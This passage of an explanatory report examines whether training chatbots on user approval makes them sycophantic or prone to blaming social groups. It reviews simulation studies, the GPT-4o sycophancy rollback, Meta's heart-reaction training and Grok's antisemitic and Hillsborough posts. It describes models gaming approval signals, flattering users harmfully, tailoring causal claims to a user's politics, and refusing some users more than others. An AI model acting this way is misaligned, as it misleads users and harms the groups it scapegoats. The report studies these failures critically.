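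One campaign statement does show a model introducing an opponent. Before training, the model described a candidate as a powerful defender of the Constitution. Afterwards, it wrote that the candidate was running to resist "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new version blames a political faction for a supposed harm. Whether it is prejudiced depends on what that faction had done and on whether the statement attributes the same hostile aim to everyone on the left. A statement for a candidate of the other party could blame billionaires in the same way. El and Zou didn't count how often training added an opponent, or which ones.

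The audience may also have had little reason to favor one opponent over another. In the main experiment, it consisted of characters from a dataset of fictional personalities, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who wants to get back to her aunt and uncle, and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Members of the second audience were described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, but not by politics, religion or ethnicity. A model trained on these audiences' choices could learn that dramatic language wins votes, but it had much less opportunity to learn which groups real voters resent.

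### From simulated people to real ones

The simulations show much more about what training does once users reward an objectionable answer than about how often real users would reward one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, for instance, and users who take a harmful risk consistently enjoy it. They reply that a small minority of gameable users is enough, as the 2 percent result shows, and that some such minority probably exists.

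The researchers give several reasons to expect that user feedback will sometimes reward bad answers. People may reward answers that support their biases, or rate an answer before its bad effects appear. They may also fail to notice that the chatbot has misled them, and some might rate answers strategically to make the chatbot worse. Each of these reasons could apply to answers that blame a group for a social outcome. For example, a user might like an accusation that fits what she already believes, and an organized group of users might reward attacks on immigrants, or on the rich, in the hope that everyone would see more of them.

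The reply is a fairly convincing argument that the risk exists, but we can't use it to estimate how large the risk is. The simulated users were unusually consistent because each followed a written instruction about what to like. Real ratings are noisier, which would slow down the learning, although a company with millions of ratings could average out much of the noise. A real company would also mix user feedback with other signals, and the people who reward prejudice might be too few, too inconsistent or too hard to identify for their ratings to influence the model.

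Both studies also relied on language models to judge the results. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to filter the training data and as the main judge of whether the resulting chatbot was still harmful. If it failed to detect a certain kind of prejudice, the filter would let those answers into the training data and the evaluation would count them as harmless. El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini as the audience and GPT-4o as the judge. They note that a simulated audience may prefer text that matches its own style, so some of the gains in approval might not carry over to people.

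The trained models were small, and all of them are now much less capable than the best models. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because they would be better at finding what users reward. But more capable models might also be better at recognizing a harmful answer, and their developers have more ways to train them not to give one. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 turns, training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase much further.

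Some evidence from real people suggests that the simulations aren't wholly misleading. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found that preference tuning could teach models to convince people that wrong answers were right. El and Zou asked 38 people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. The participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to the result with simulated shoppers. But the sample was small, and the participants were shopping for electronics. The test shows that what the model learned about selling also worked on people, but it doesn't show whether real voters would prefer the more populist statements.

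OpenAI's safeguards also limited the political experiments by blocking El and Zou from training GPT-4o-mini on election content through the company's service. The two met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. Such safeguards can stop an outside customer from training a model to win votes, but they wouldn't prevent a general-purpose chatbot from learning to please users who ask about politics.

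El and Zou suggest that real users might do better than simulated ones because they know about the world and can penalize a model for making things up. How much this would help with group blame depends on what users can check. The packer used to work at the warehouse, so she would know at once if a chatbot wrongly told her that immigrants had taken over her old shift, but she would find it much harder to judge a claim that immigrants cause most of the country's unemployment. Her feedback could therefore discourage false statements about her warehouse but have little effect on false generalizations about immigrants.

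## Cases from deployed chatbots

OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on real users' reactions and described the results. Neither company reports that its chatbot began to blame social groups. xAI's chatbot Grok did blame a group in July 2025, but the company attributes this to written instructions rather than preference tuning.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation). On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

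OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company hasn't published the weights of its reward signals, but a hypothetical example shows how the thumbs-up signal could have weakened the main one. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a frank one, while the thumbs-up signal scores it 1 point above. If developers add the thumbs-up signal at a quarter of the main signal's weight, the flattering answer comes out 0.05 points ahead, so training that used to discourage flattery would now slightly encourage it.

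Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a similar explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their New York Times report, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, says the company's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the rollback was not a clean comparison between a model trained on approval and one that wasn't. OpenAI restored a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. In its first account, the company also described thumbs data as a normal part of training its models, so it isn't clear how much the same kind of feedback influenced the March version.

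OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which gave different versions to different users, the version OpenAI later released did best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

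The expert testers' unease turned out to be the best sign of the model's sycophancy, but such impressions might be less useful for detecting prejudice. This model's flattery was obvious in ordinary conversation. If a model blamed immigrants only when the user did, a tester would have to write as such a user to notice. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A tester with a new account would miss this effect because the model would have no past conversations to remember.

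### What people documented

Nobody appears to have documented a prejudiced or scapegoating answer from the withdrawn version. The examples that circulated were about the users themselves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a user who said he was going to stop taking his medication, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of him. Fortune reported that the chatbot enthusiastically encouraged someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". Another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential.

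OpenAI's admission that the model fueled anger comes closest to the packer's case, but the company doesn't say whom the users were angry at.

Frequent, open racism would probably have come to light, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and many of them were looking for embarrassing answers to share. The lack of examples is weaker evidence against quiet agreement, since a user who was pleased to have her suspicions about immigrants confirmed would have had little reason to post the answer as a fault. The version was also available for only a few days, which limited the time for examples to appear.

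### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when A/B tests look good, and it planned an optional testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These changes could catch a model that agrees too readily, but OpenAI didn't mention testing how its models explain unemployment or crime.

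The company also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users later regret following, as the man who stopped his medication may. It would help less in the packer's case. If a chatbot tells her that immigrants are the reason she can't find work, her later experience is unlikely to prove it wrong, and she may be just as satisfied with the answer a year later.

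Commercial pressure to please users also continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

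### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled trial at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "love reaction", but they do this for only about 1 answer in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted slightly better than thumbs-up ratings whether new users would still be active in their second week.

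The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had received hearts, to estimate how likely an answer was to receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments, and differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. The researchers released each version to randomly chosen users, who sent each version at least a million prompts.

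| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. According to the paper's introduction, the models achieved such gains while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which overstates how well the aggressive version did. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, although a percentage change in such a score has no clear meaning, and its rate of safety violations rose by more than a percentage point.

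The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the aggressive version sometimes said it turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained versions ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline. This could make the evidence-weighing answer less likely for a reason unrelated to prejudice, because that answer asks the packer what explanation the warehouse gave.

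Han and colleagues didn't measure whom the chatbot blamed. Users seem more likely to give a heart to a consoling answer than to a scapegoating one. One reply that the reward model scored highly used street slang to tell a user that "thug life" was only part of their story and that they could choose a different path. It matched a style of speech and encouraged the user without accusing anyone. A thumbs-up also suits an angry accusation better than a heart does, so the choice of button may affect which answers feedback favors.

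The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. But that reward was based on hostile prompts and harmful requests, so it might not penalize a calm but inaccurate answer to a sincere question about a lost job.

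The reward model's input also included up to ten turns of conversation before each answer, so it could have learned that different users like different answers, as the simulated-user experiments would predict. Han and colleagues checked the trained chatbots by reading examples and running a program that classifies tone. They acknowledge that these checks don't cover enough to detect finer changes, which could include a shift in how the chatbots explained social problems.

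### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it claimed that a woman in a screenshot was named Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It also presented her surname as part of a pattern. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism, according to CBS News. It named Adolf Hitler when one account asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem.

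Grok also misidentified the woman. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR story, reports that what appears to be the same video was on TikTok four years before the floods. Grok acknowledged the error several times but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. Its explanation was prejudiced because it attributed hostility toward white people to Jews as a group, and it used the misidentified woman as evidence.

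xAI apologized that Saturday. The company said that a software update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes its statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI was therefore blaming what it had told the model to do, not how people's ratings had trained it.

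Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI held responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". The company says it identified them through experiments that included ablations (removing parts of a system to see what changes).

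xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to engage the user, and made it reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Musk called Grok "too eager to please".

That sounds very much like sycophancy, and it is the part of the case most relevant to preference tuning. The instructions explicitly called for the chatbot to be engaging and match the user, both of which user feedback can also reward. If xAI's diagnosis is right, a chatbot steered that way can end up blaming a group when the people in the conversation already do. But one of the lines also invited the chatbot to be offensive, which a thumbs-up doesn't do by itself.

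xAI's explanation may be incomplete. NPR pointed to a different instruction, which was not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI had added it that weekend and removed it on the Tuesday. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by the posts, because language models first learn from unfiltered online text. The two explanations are compatible, since instructions can make an answer more likely, but the model must first have learned how to write it. Preference tuning might also have made Grok more likely to follow a hostile thread, though no public evidence shows that it did.

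Changing the system prompt can also change what a chatbot tells all its users. The New York Times asked Grok political questions under successive versions of its prompt. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, although Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. If a deployed chatbot's default explanation shifts within days, outsiders would therefore need to rule out a new system prompt before attributing the shift to feedback.

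### Looking for a case that joins the two

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which training on user feedback led a deployed chatbot to blame a social group. In the OpenAI and Meta cases, feedback changed a chatbot's behavior, but nobody reported that it blamed a group. In the Grok case, the chatbot did blame a group, but the stated cause was something other than feedback.

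In 2016, Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist and antisemitic statements within a day of its release. They did this through the messages they sent it, not by rating its answers, so the incident is not an example of training on user feedback.

The closest case from 2026 again involves Grok. In March, X users asked it for "vulgar" posts, including some about football clubs. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that Grok falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 of them. This is a clear example of scapegoating. The police had also blamed the fans at first, but inquests concluded in 2016 that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Carroll (2026), in *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*, adds that Sky News also found posts abusing Islam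 and Hinduism.

These users asked for abuse outright, so Grok didn't have to infer what they wanted. Training on user feedback could still have made a model more willing to comply, since Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users disliked refusals. Neither report connects the Hillsborough posts to training of that kind.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it would be if companies routinely disclosed how they train their chatbots. OpenAI explained its reward signals only after an embarrassing failure. Grok's posts were unusually easy to catch because anyone on X could read them, including people who found them abhorrent. xAI thanked the users whose feedback helped identify the problem. The packer's conversation is private, so probably no one who might report a scapegoating answer would ever see it.

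## How current models explain success and failure to different users

The packer's conversation is private, but researchers can write to a chatbot as someone like her and compare its answers with those it gives other users. They have done this mostly with political questions. *Talent or Luck?* deals more directly with success and failure, but its prompts don't describe the user, so it shows which causes models choose by default.

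### Explaining a stranger's success or failure

Raj and colleagues had GPT-4o write 400 short templates in which somebody succeeds or fails in areas such as education, health care and work. They filled in names and identities to produce about 140,000 prompts. A prompt might describe Carlos, who is Hispanic, receiving repeated warnings from his supervisor, and then list four possible reasons: too little effort, too little ability, a task that was too hard, or bad luck. The identities covered men and women, 15 nationalities, six racial or ethnic groups and six religions.

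The researchers took the probability that a model gave to each reason and calculated a score:

d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

Suppose a model assigns 50 percent to effort, 10 percent to ability, 30 percent to difficulty and 10 percent to luck. The score is 0.6 for effort and ability minus 0.4 for difficulty and luck, or 0.2. A positive score means the model favors internal causes, crediting Carlos if he succeeded and blaming him if he failed. Because the score adds effort and ability together, it can't show whether the model is calling Carlos lazy or incapable, although a stereotype may involve only one of these.

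Of the three models, Aya-Expanse-8B mostly chose difficulty and luck as explanations, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B chose effort most often. Raj and colleagues conclude that models give marginalized groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, and some of their results support this. For example, when Qwen explained the success of two people in the same prompt, it tended to attribute an East Asian person's success to outside causes.

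Other results don't fit a pattern of prejudice against marginalized groups. The models often gave internal causes for the failures of Russian, French and German people, who aren't obviously marginalized. When Qwen explained two people's failures together, it blamed White people more and East Asian people less. White men and Black men both received mostly external explanations when they appeared alone. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, which would mean more credit for successes but more blame for failures.

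The researchers also conclude that models give less credit for success and more blame for failure when two people appear together. All three models assigned more blame, but only Qwen gave less credit, while Aya and Llama gave more.

The statistical tests don't settle which groups the models favor. After a standard correction for running many tests, 78 to 89 percent of the results were significant, depending on the model and the type of identity. But each test compared a group's score with zero, not with another group's score. A model that blamed every failure on laziness, regardless of who had failed, would get significant results on all of these tests without favoring anyone. Some templates would also raise every group's scores because they already suggest an internal cause. In one, the person "was passed over for a promotion due to underperformance".

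Small differences between groups could also be noise. When the researchers changed "a German" to "who is German", and did the same for other nationalities, Llama usually chose the same reason in 88 to 97 percent of cases. For African people in sports, it did so in only 80 percent.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that models explain identical outcomes differently for different people, but weak evidence about which groups get the least favorable explanations. It also can't detect scapegoating, because none of the four answer options involves blaming a group. A model asked about the packer could choose "bad luck" but not "immigrants". The prompts also include so little detail about what happened that no choice is clearly correct.

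### When the prompt includes someone else's explanation

In another part of the study, the prompt also included an observer's explanation. For example, an observer might say that Carlos received the warnings because he was unlucky, and the model then had to choose a reason itself. Raj and colleagues compared prompts that gave only the observer's explanation with prompts that also gave the observer's identity.

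This part of the study most resembles the case of a user who already has a theory, though the observer isn't the person asking. Naming the observer's identity changed the models' choices most when the observer had blamed difficulty or luck, and made little difference when the observer had mentioned effort or ability.

The direction of the change is less clear. Raj and colleagues say that the observer's identity amplified the role of circumstances. But they calculate each shift as the original score minus the new one, and report that the shifts became more negative. By that formula, the explanations became more internal, so the identity would have reduced the influence of an observer who blamed luck.

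The study also reports different results about which models were most sensitive to identity. In its summary of the raw shifts, identity mattered most in the larger models, but a second measure, which compares the shifts with and without an identity, shows the strongest influence on explanations of success in Aya, the smallest of the three. The study shows that another person's explanation can change a model's own, but we can't conclude that models defer more to observers from one group than to those from another.

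### When users state their politics

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) kept the questions the same and varied who was asking. They collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main test used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to the survey answers of Democrats or Republicans.

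| Who was asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models, all of which moved in both directions. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by how far the models' answers were from each party's. But the answers already leaned Democratic on about three quarters of the questions, so they had much less room to move left. The progressive cue closed about half of the remaining gap, while the conservative cue removed between 40 and 80 percent of the Democratic-leaning answers. The two shifts look much more alike relative to the room available, so the larger shift to the right doesn't necessarily mean that the models adapted more readily to conservatives.

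The researchers also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models named the answer Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a progressive Democrat and 19 percent for a conservative Republican. Most models guessed that an undescribed asker was a researcher or pollster, so Törnberg and Schimmel argue that ordinary tests of political bias partly measure a model's prediction of what the tester wants. However, the answers changed only a little when the asker was a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American". The models would therefore probably still lean left for many users who don't mention politics.

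Another objection is that "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could sound like a request to answer as a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect. They argue that it can't explain all of it, because the models that started furthest left shifted most to the right, whereas a model with firm views should resist such a request. But models that simply followed the request would end up in roughly the same place, so those that started further left would also shift more. With only six models, the correlation can't separate the two explanations.

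Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave models short biographies of the user that combined politics with race, gender, age and education. Politics affected the answers far more than the other characteristics, which had small and inconsistent effects. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models they tested. The newer commercial models adapted less but still noticeably. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers differed by 0.61 points, and GPT-6 Luna's by 0.68. If this carries over to the packer's question, telling a chatbot that she is a conservative would change its answer much more than telling it that she is 56.

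A user can also reveal her politics through the words she chooses. The same researchers asked matched questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, changing the terms made seven open-weight models switch sides in 16.9 percent of pairs and three commercial models in 4.2 percent. Most of the commercial models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9 percent of its multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent. Wording had the smallest effect on immigration questions, at 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 for the war in Gaza. The packer's choice of words may therefore matter less than that of someone asking about another topic.

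### Labels and opinions

A user's political label and stated opinion usually go together, but a model may respond to them differently. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item containing facts to support each side. In one item, stricter air quality rules had raised new investment in renewable energy by 22 percent and compliance spending at factories by 12 percent.

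Thirteen models then commented on the news. Some prompts described the user as one of nine American political types, such as "Progressive Left" or "Committed Conservatives". Others included a first-person argument for one side without identifying its writer. Three language models, including two of the 13 being tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted their answers toward the user's political label, even when the user hadn't expressed an opinion. Most also shifted toward a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76). Answers to users with right-wing and left-wing labels differed by 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 but only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When users stated opinions instead, Llama's answers differed by 10.3 points, while Kimi's differed by 5.2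 points in the opposite direction, away from the user's opinion.

A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have missed the model whose answers shifted most in the study. When a prompt contained both a label and a stated opinion, the second signal added little to the effect of the first. When the two conflicted, the label sometimes had the stronger effect. Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right when a user labeled as a Committed Conservative argued for the left. A model like that might give the packer a stereotypically conservative view of immigrants even if she had just blamed the warehouse's owners.

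The judges also flagged comments that treated one position as the only defensible one, or left out facts that helped the other side.

| What the model knew about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political label | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

This resembles the selective answer that gives the packer one figure about the Czech border and leaves out the other. But the comments concerned policy and didn't necessarily blame anyone. The judges' ratings are also only moderately reliable, since their average scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 answers. And the instructions gave the models the background of the user they were writing for and asked for an opinion, which encourages some tailoring.

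### Six systems in conversation

Few people start a conversation with a chatbot by labelling their politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who gradually revealed their views, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The study covers 7,500 conversations with six systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either.

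In the table, 10 means that abortion should be legal in all cases, or that climate change is serious and human-caused. The averages leave out refusals.

| System | Refusals on abortion | Range of averages on abortion, by type of user | Climate: user who strongly accepts the science | Climate: strong skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8–8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate | 9.9 | 9.8 |
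| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1–4.1 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1–8.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7–8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None | 10.0 | 9.5 |

On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone, giving strong liberals a firmly liberal answer and strong conservatives something close to a compromise. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and in only about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else, though its positions were moderate. Grok gave conservative users conservative answers, while its answers to liberals averaged near the middle of the scale. The averages for systems that usually refused are less certain because they come from few answers.

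A system that refused a direct question could still have taken the user's side earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek refused most direct questions about abortion, but it had already sided with users while they were describing their views. Its replies to their final statements averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. The packer's chatbot could similarly agree with her complaints about immigrants for several messages, then decline to say whether they took her job.

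Climate change is the topic most relevant to explanations because it includes a question about causes. Four systems gave almost the same answer to everyone. Gemma's answers also stayed close to the scientific consensus, but only about half of its answers to skeptics took a position. Grok's answers to skeptics usually attributed climate change to humans but played down how serious it is. However, 22 percent of its answers to one group of skeptics and 31 percent of its answers to the other fully agreed with them that the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

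Agreement with the user explains only part of Grok's behavior, however. Even for users who strongly accepted the science, Grok's answers averaged 8.4, below the 9.6 it gave when the user had revealed nothing. Something about the longer conversation seems to have moved Grok away from the consensus whatever the user believed, and users' skepticism moved it further.

All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period. This is reassuring about one extreme case, but it is weak evidence about milder prejudice, which may be harder for a model to detect. All six also adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so they could follow a user's preferences, but something kept them from doing so on climate change and Nazism.

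### Left and right

These studies don't agree on a general direction of bias. Törnberg and Schimmel found larger shifts for conservatives, partly because the models started on the left. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the reverse when they varied the wording and assumptions of a question. Answers moved by 0.74 points on average when the question leaned toward the side that liberal biographies also favored, compared with 0.23 when it leaned toward the other side. In Timoneda's study, the direction depended on the system.

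Models can also treat users unequally by answering some less often than others, which a count of agreeable answers would miss. On abortion, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused to answer conservatives more often than liberals, while Claude refused liberals more often. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer to only 59 percent of the prompts with a user biography, and it failed more often when the user was conservative.

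None of these results shows whether models blame groups more readily when talking to users on one side of politics than the other. A model could move far to the right on immigration policy without disparaging immigrants, or move only slightly to the left while describing every employer as greedy.

### Real chat histories

These experiments used invented users, most of whom clearly revealed their politics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead used the chat histories of 38 American students. Seventeen described themselves as liberal or very liberal, 11 as conservative or very conservative, and 10 as moderate. For two weeks they asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each.

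GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then explained one policy the government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including immigration, inflation and criminal justice. They did this once with the student's history and once without it. The students used a four-point scale to rate how closely each explanation matched their own views, without knowing which explanations had used their history.

On average, adding the history made no significant difference, with a change of 0.18 points for Claude and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini. But the explanations did match students' views more closely when the model had worked out their politics. Each model also wrote a description of the student's political views, which the student rated for accuracy. When students rated the description very accurate, the explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher on matching their views than when the model had declined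 to guess. This modest effect may partly reflect generous raters, since the same students judged both the description and the explanations.

GPT-4.1 Mini guessed the politics of 71 percent of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude did so for 45 percent, even though most of the conversations were about coursework, writing and everyday tasks.

In a separate test of personal quarrels, Jain and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user 45 percentage points more often when given a memory profile, a short summary of the user like those many commercial chatbots store. The full history raised the rate by only 12 points. They didn't test political explanations with a memory profile, so the political results might understate what a chatbot with memory would do. However, the students were asking for a policy, not the cause of a problem, so the study doesn't show that their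 histories changed whom the models blamed.

### Agreeing with a stereotype

A more direct test of prejudice would have the user assert a stereotype or ask the model to agree with one. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy's 2025 master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, comes close to this. Roy gave a Mistral model sycophantic prompts, designed to draw out agreement with biased beliefs, and more neutral prompts for comparison. Other language models, used as judges, flagged more answers as biased under the sycophantic prompts in all six categories, and the problem was worst for gender and race.

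The result makes it more plausible that sycophancy can extend to prejudice, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Roy tested only one model and used adversarial prompts, which mainly show what a determined user could extract rather than what the packer would hear after a sincere question. Language models also judged the answers, and they may mistake a quoted stereotype for an endorsed one or overlook a politely worded one. Finally, an answer can be biased without explaining anything. "Women are bad drivers" is a stereotype, but it becomes a prejudiced explanation only when somebody uses it to explain a particular outcome, such as a rise in accidents.

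Other evidence is less direct. Cheng and colleagues found that models usually didn't challenge doubtful assumptions in requests for advice, but most of those assumptions weren't about social groups. In the Hillsborough posts, Grok blamed a group when users asked it for abuse. Neither finding directly covers a user who sincerely believes that immigrants are lazy and mentions it while asking about something else.

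### Fair adaptation and changed causes

A chatbot can adapt to the packer without misleading her. It can use her vocabulary, including her word for people who are in the country illegally. It can also change its emphasis, for example by starting with how immigration affects workers without a high school diploma if she is one of them. If she asks what the government should do, it can suggest policies that fit her values. For example, it might honestly suggest stricter enforcement to a conservative and a higher minimum wage to a liberal.

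Most of Jain and colleagues' results may be of this kind. A government could adopt many policies on immigration, so a model that chose a different one for each student wouldn't have contradicted itself. They point out that deciding how much mirroring is excessive takes judgment.

Some of the effects that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found may also be reasonable. Besides changing single words, they compared questions with different assumptions, such as that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy grow. Changing the assumption had an average effect of 1.14 points, compared with 0.74 for changing the wording. But both assumptions can be true, so a model that accepts each of them in turn isn't necessarily inconsistent. A model is harder to excuse if it supports a policy when the question uses the term "undocumented migrants" but opposes the same policy when the term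 is "illegal immigrants".

Emphasis becomes misleading when the answer omits something that would change the user's conclusion. The missing facts that Fu and colleagues' judges flagged come closer to misleading the user in this way, and so does an answer that gives the packer only one of the two figures from the Czech border.

A changed causal claim is different, because the cause of an event doesn't depend on who asks about it. How much an answer blames immigration for the packer's dismissal from the warehouse should depend on evidence, such as her statement that workers on temporary visas replaced her whole shift, and not on her politics. A model that told her immigrants were the main cause, but told a liberal colleague from the same shift that they had nothing to do with it, would be misinforming at least one of them.

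By this standard, Grok's answers about the climate are the clearest failure in these studies. It told some skeptics that warming was mostly natural, though their stated beliefs were not evidence for that claim. But those answers didn't blame a social group. Most of the other systems kept their account of the climate consistent even when they adapted to users on abortion, so a model can evidently adapt to a user's politics without changing its causal claims. Immigration may be a harder test because the evidence is less settled, so a model can lean further toward the user's view before it says something plainly false.

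### Why these results don't identify the cause

These findings fit the theory that preference tuning rewards agreement. But we might see the same results if preference tuning played no part, because the studies examined finished models, which had already learned from ordinary text, example answers and ratings.

Pretraining alone could produce much of the pattern. In books and online discussions, a passage that begins with a conservative introducing themselves often continues with conservative opinions. A model that learned to predict such text would tend to continue it the same way, even if no one had rewarded it for agreeing. Yang and colleagues found that Tülu 3 already sided with users' stated opinions most of the time after pretraining.

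Training a model to follow instructions could have a similar effect, since a helpful answer often takes the user's background into account. Developers may also add a system prompt, but Törnberg and Schimmel didn't use one, so it can't explain their results. Any stage of training could still be the source.

Comparing models doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in many ways at once. For example, Raj and colleagues found that larger Llama models chose internal causes more often than smaller ones. They attribute this to size and say they held the training data constant. But the three models came from different releases, Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so their training may also have differed. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues couldn't link their models' susceptibility to any particular training method, because the methods developers have described differ in several respects.

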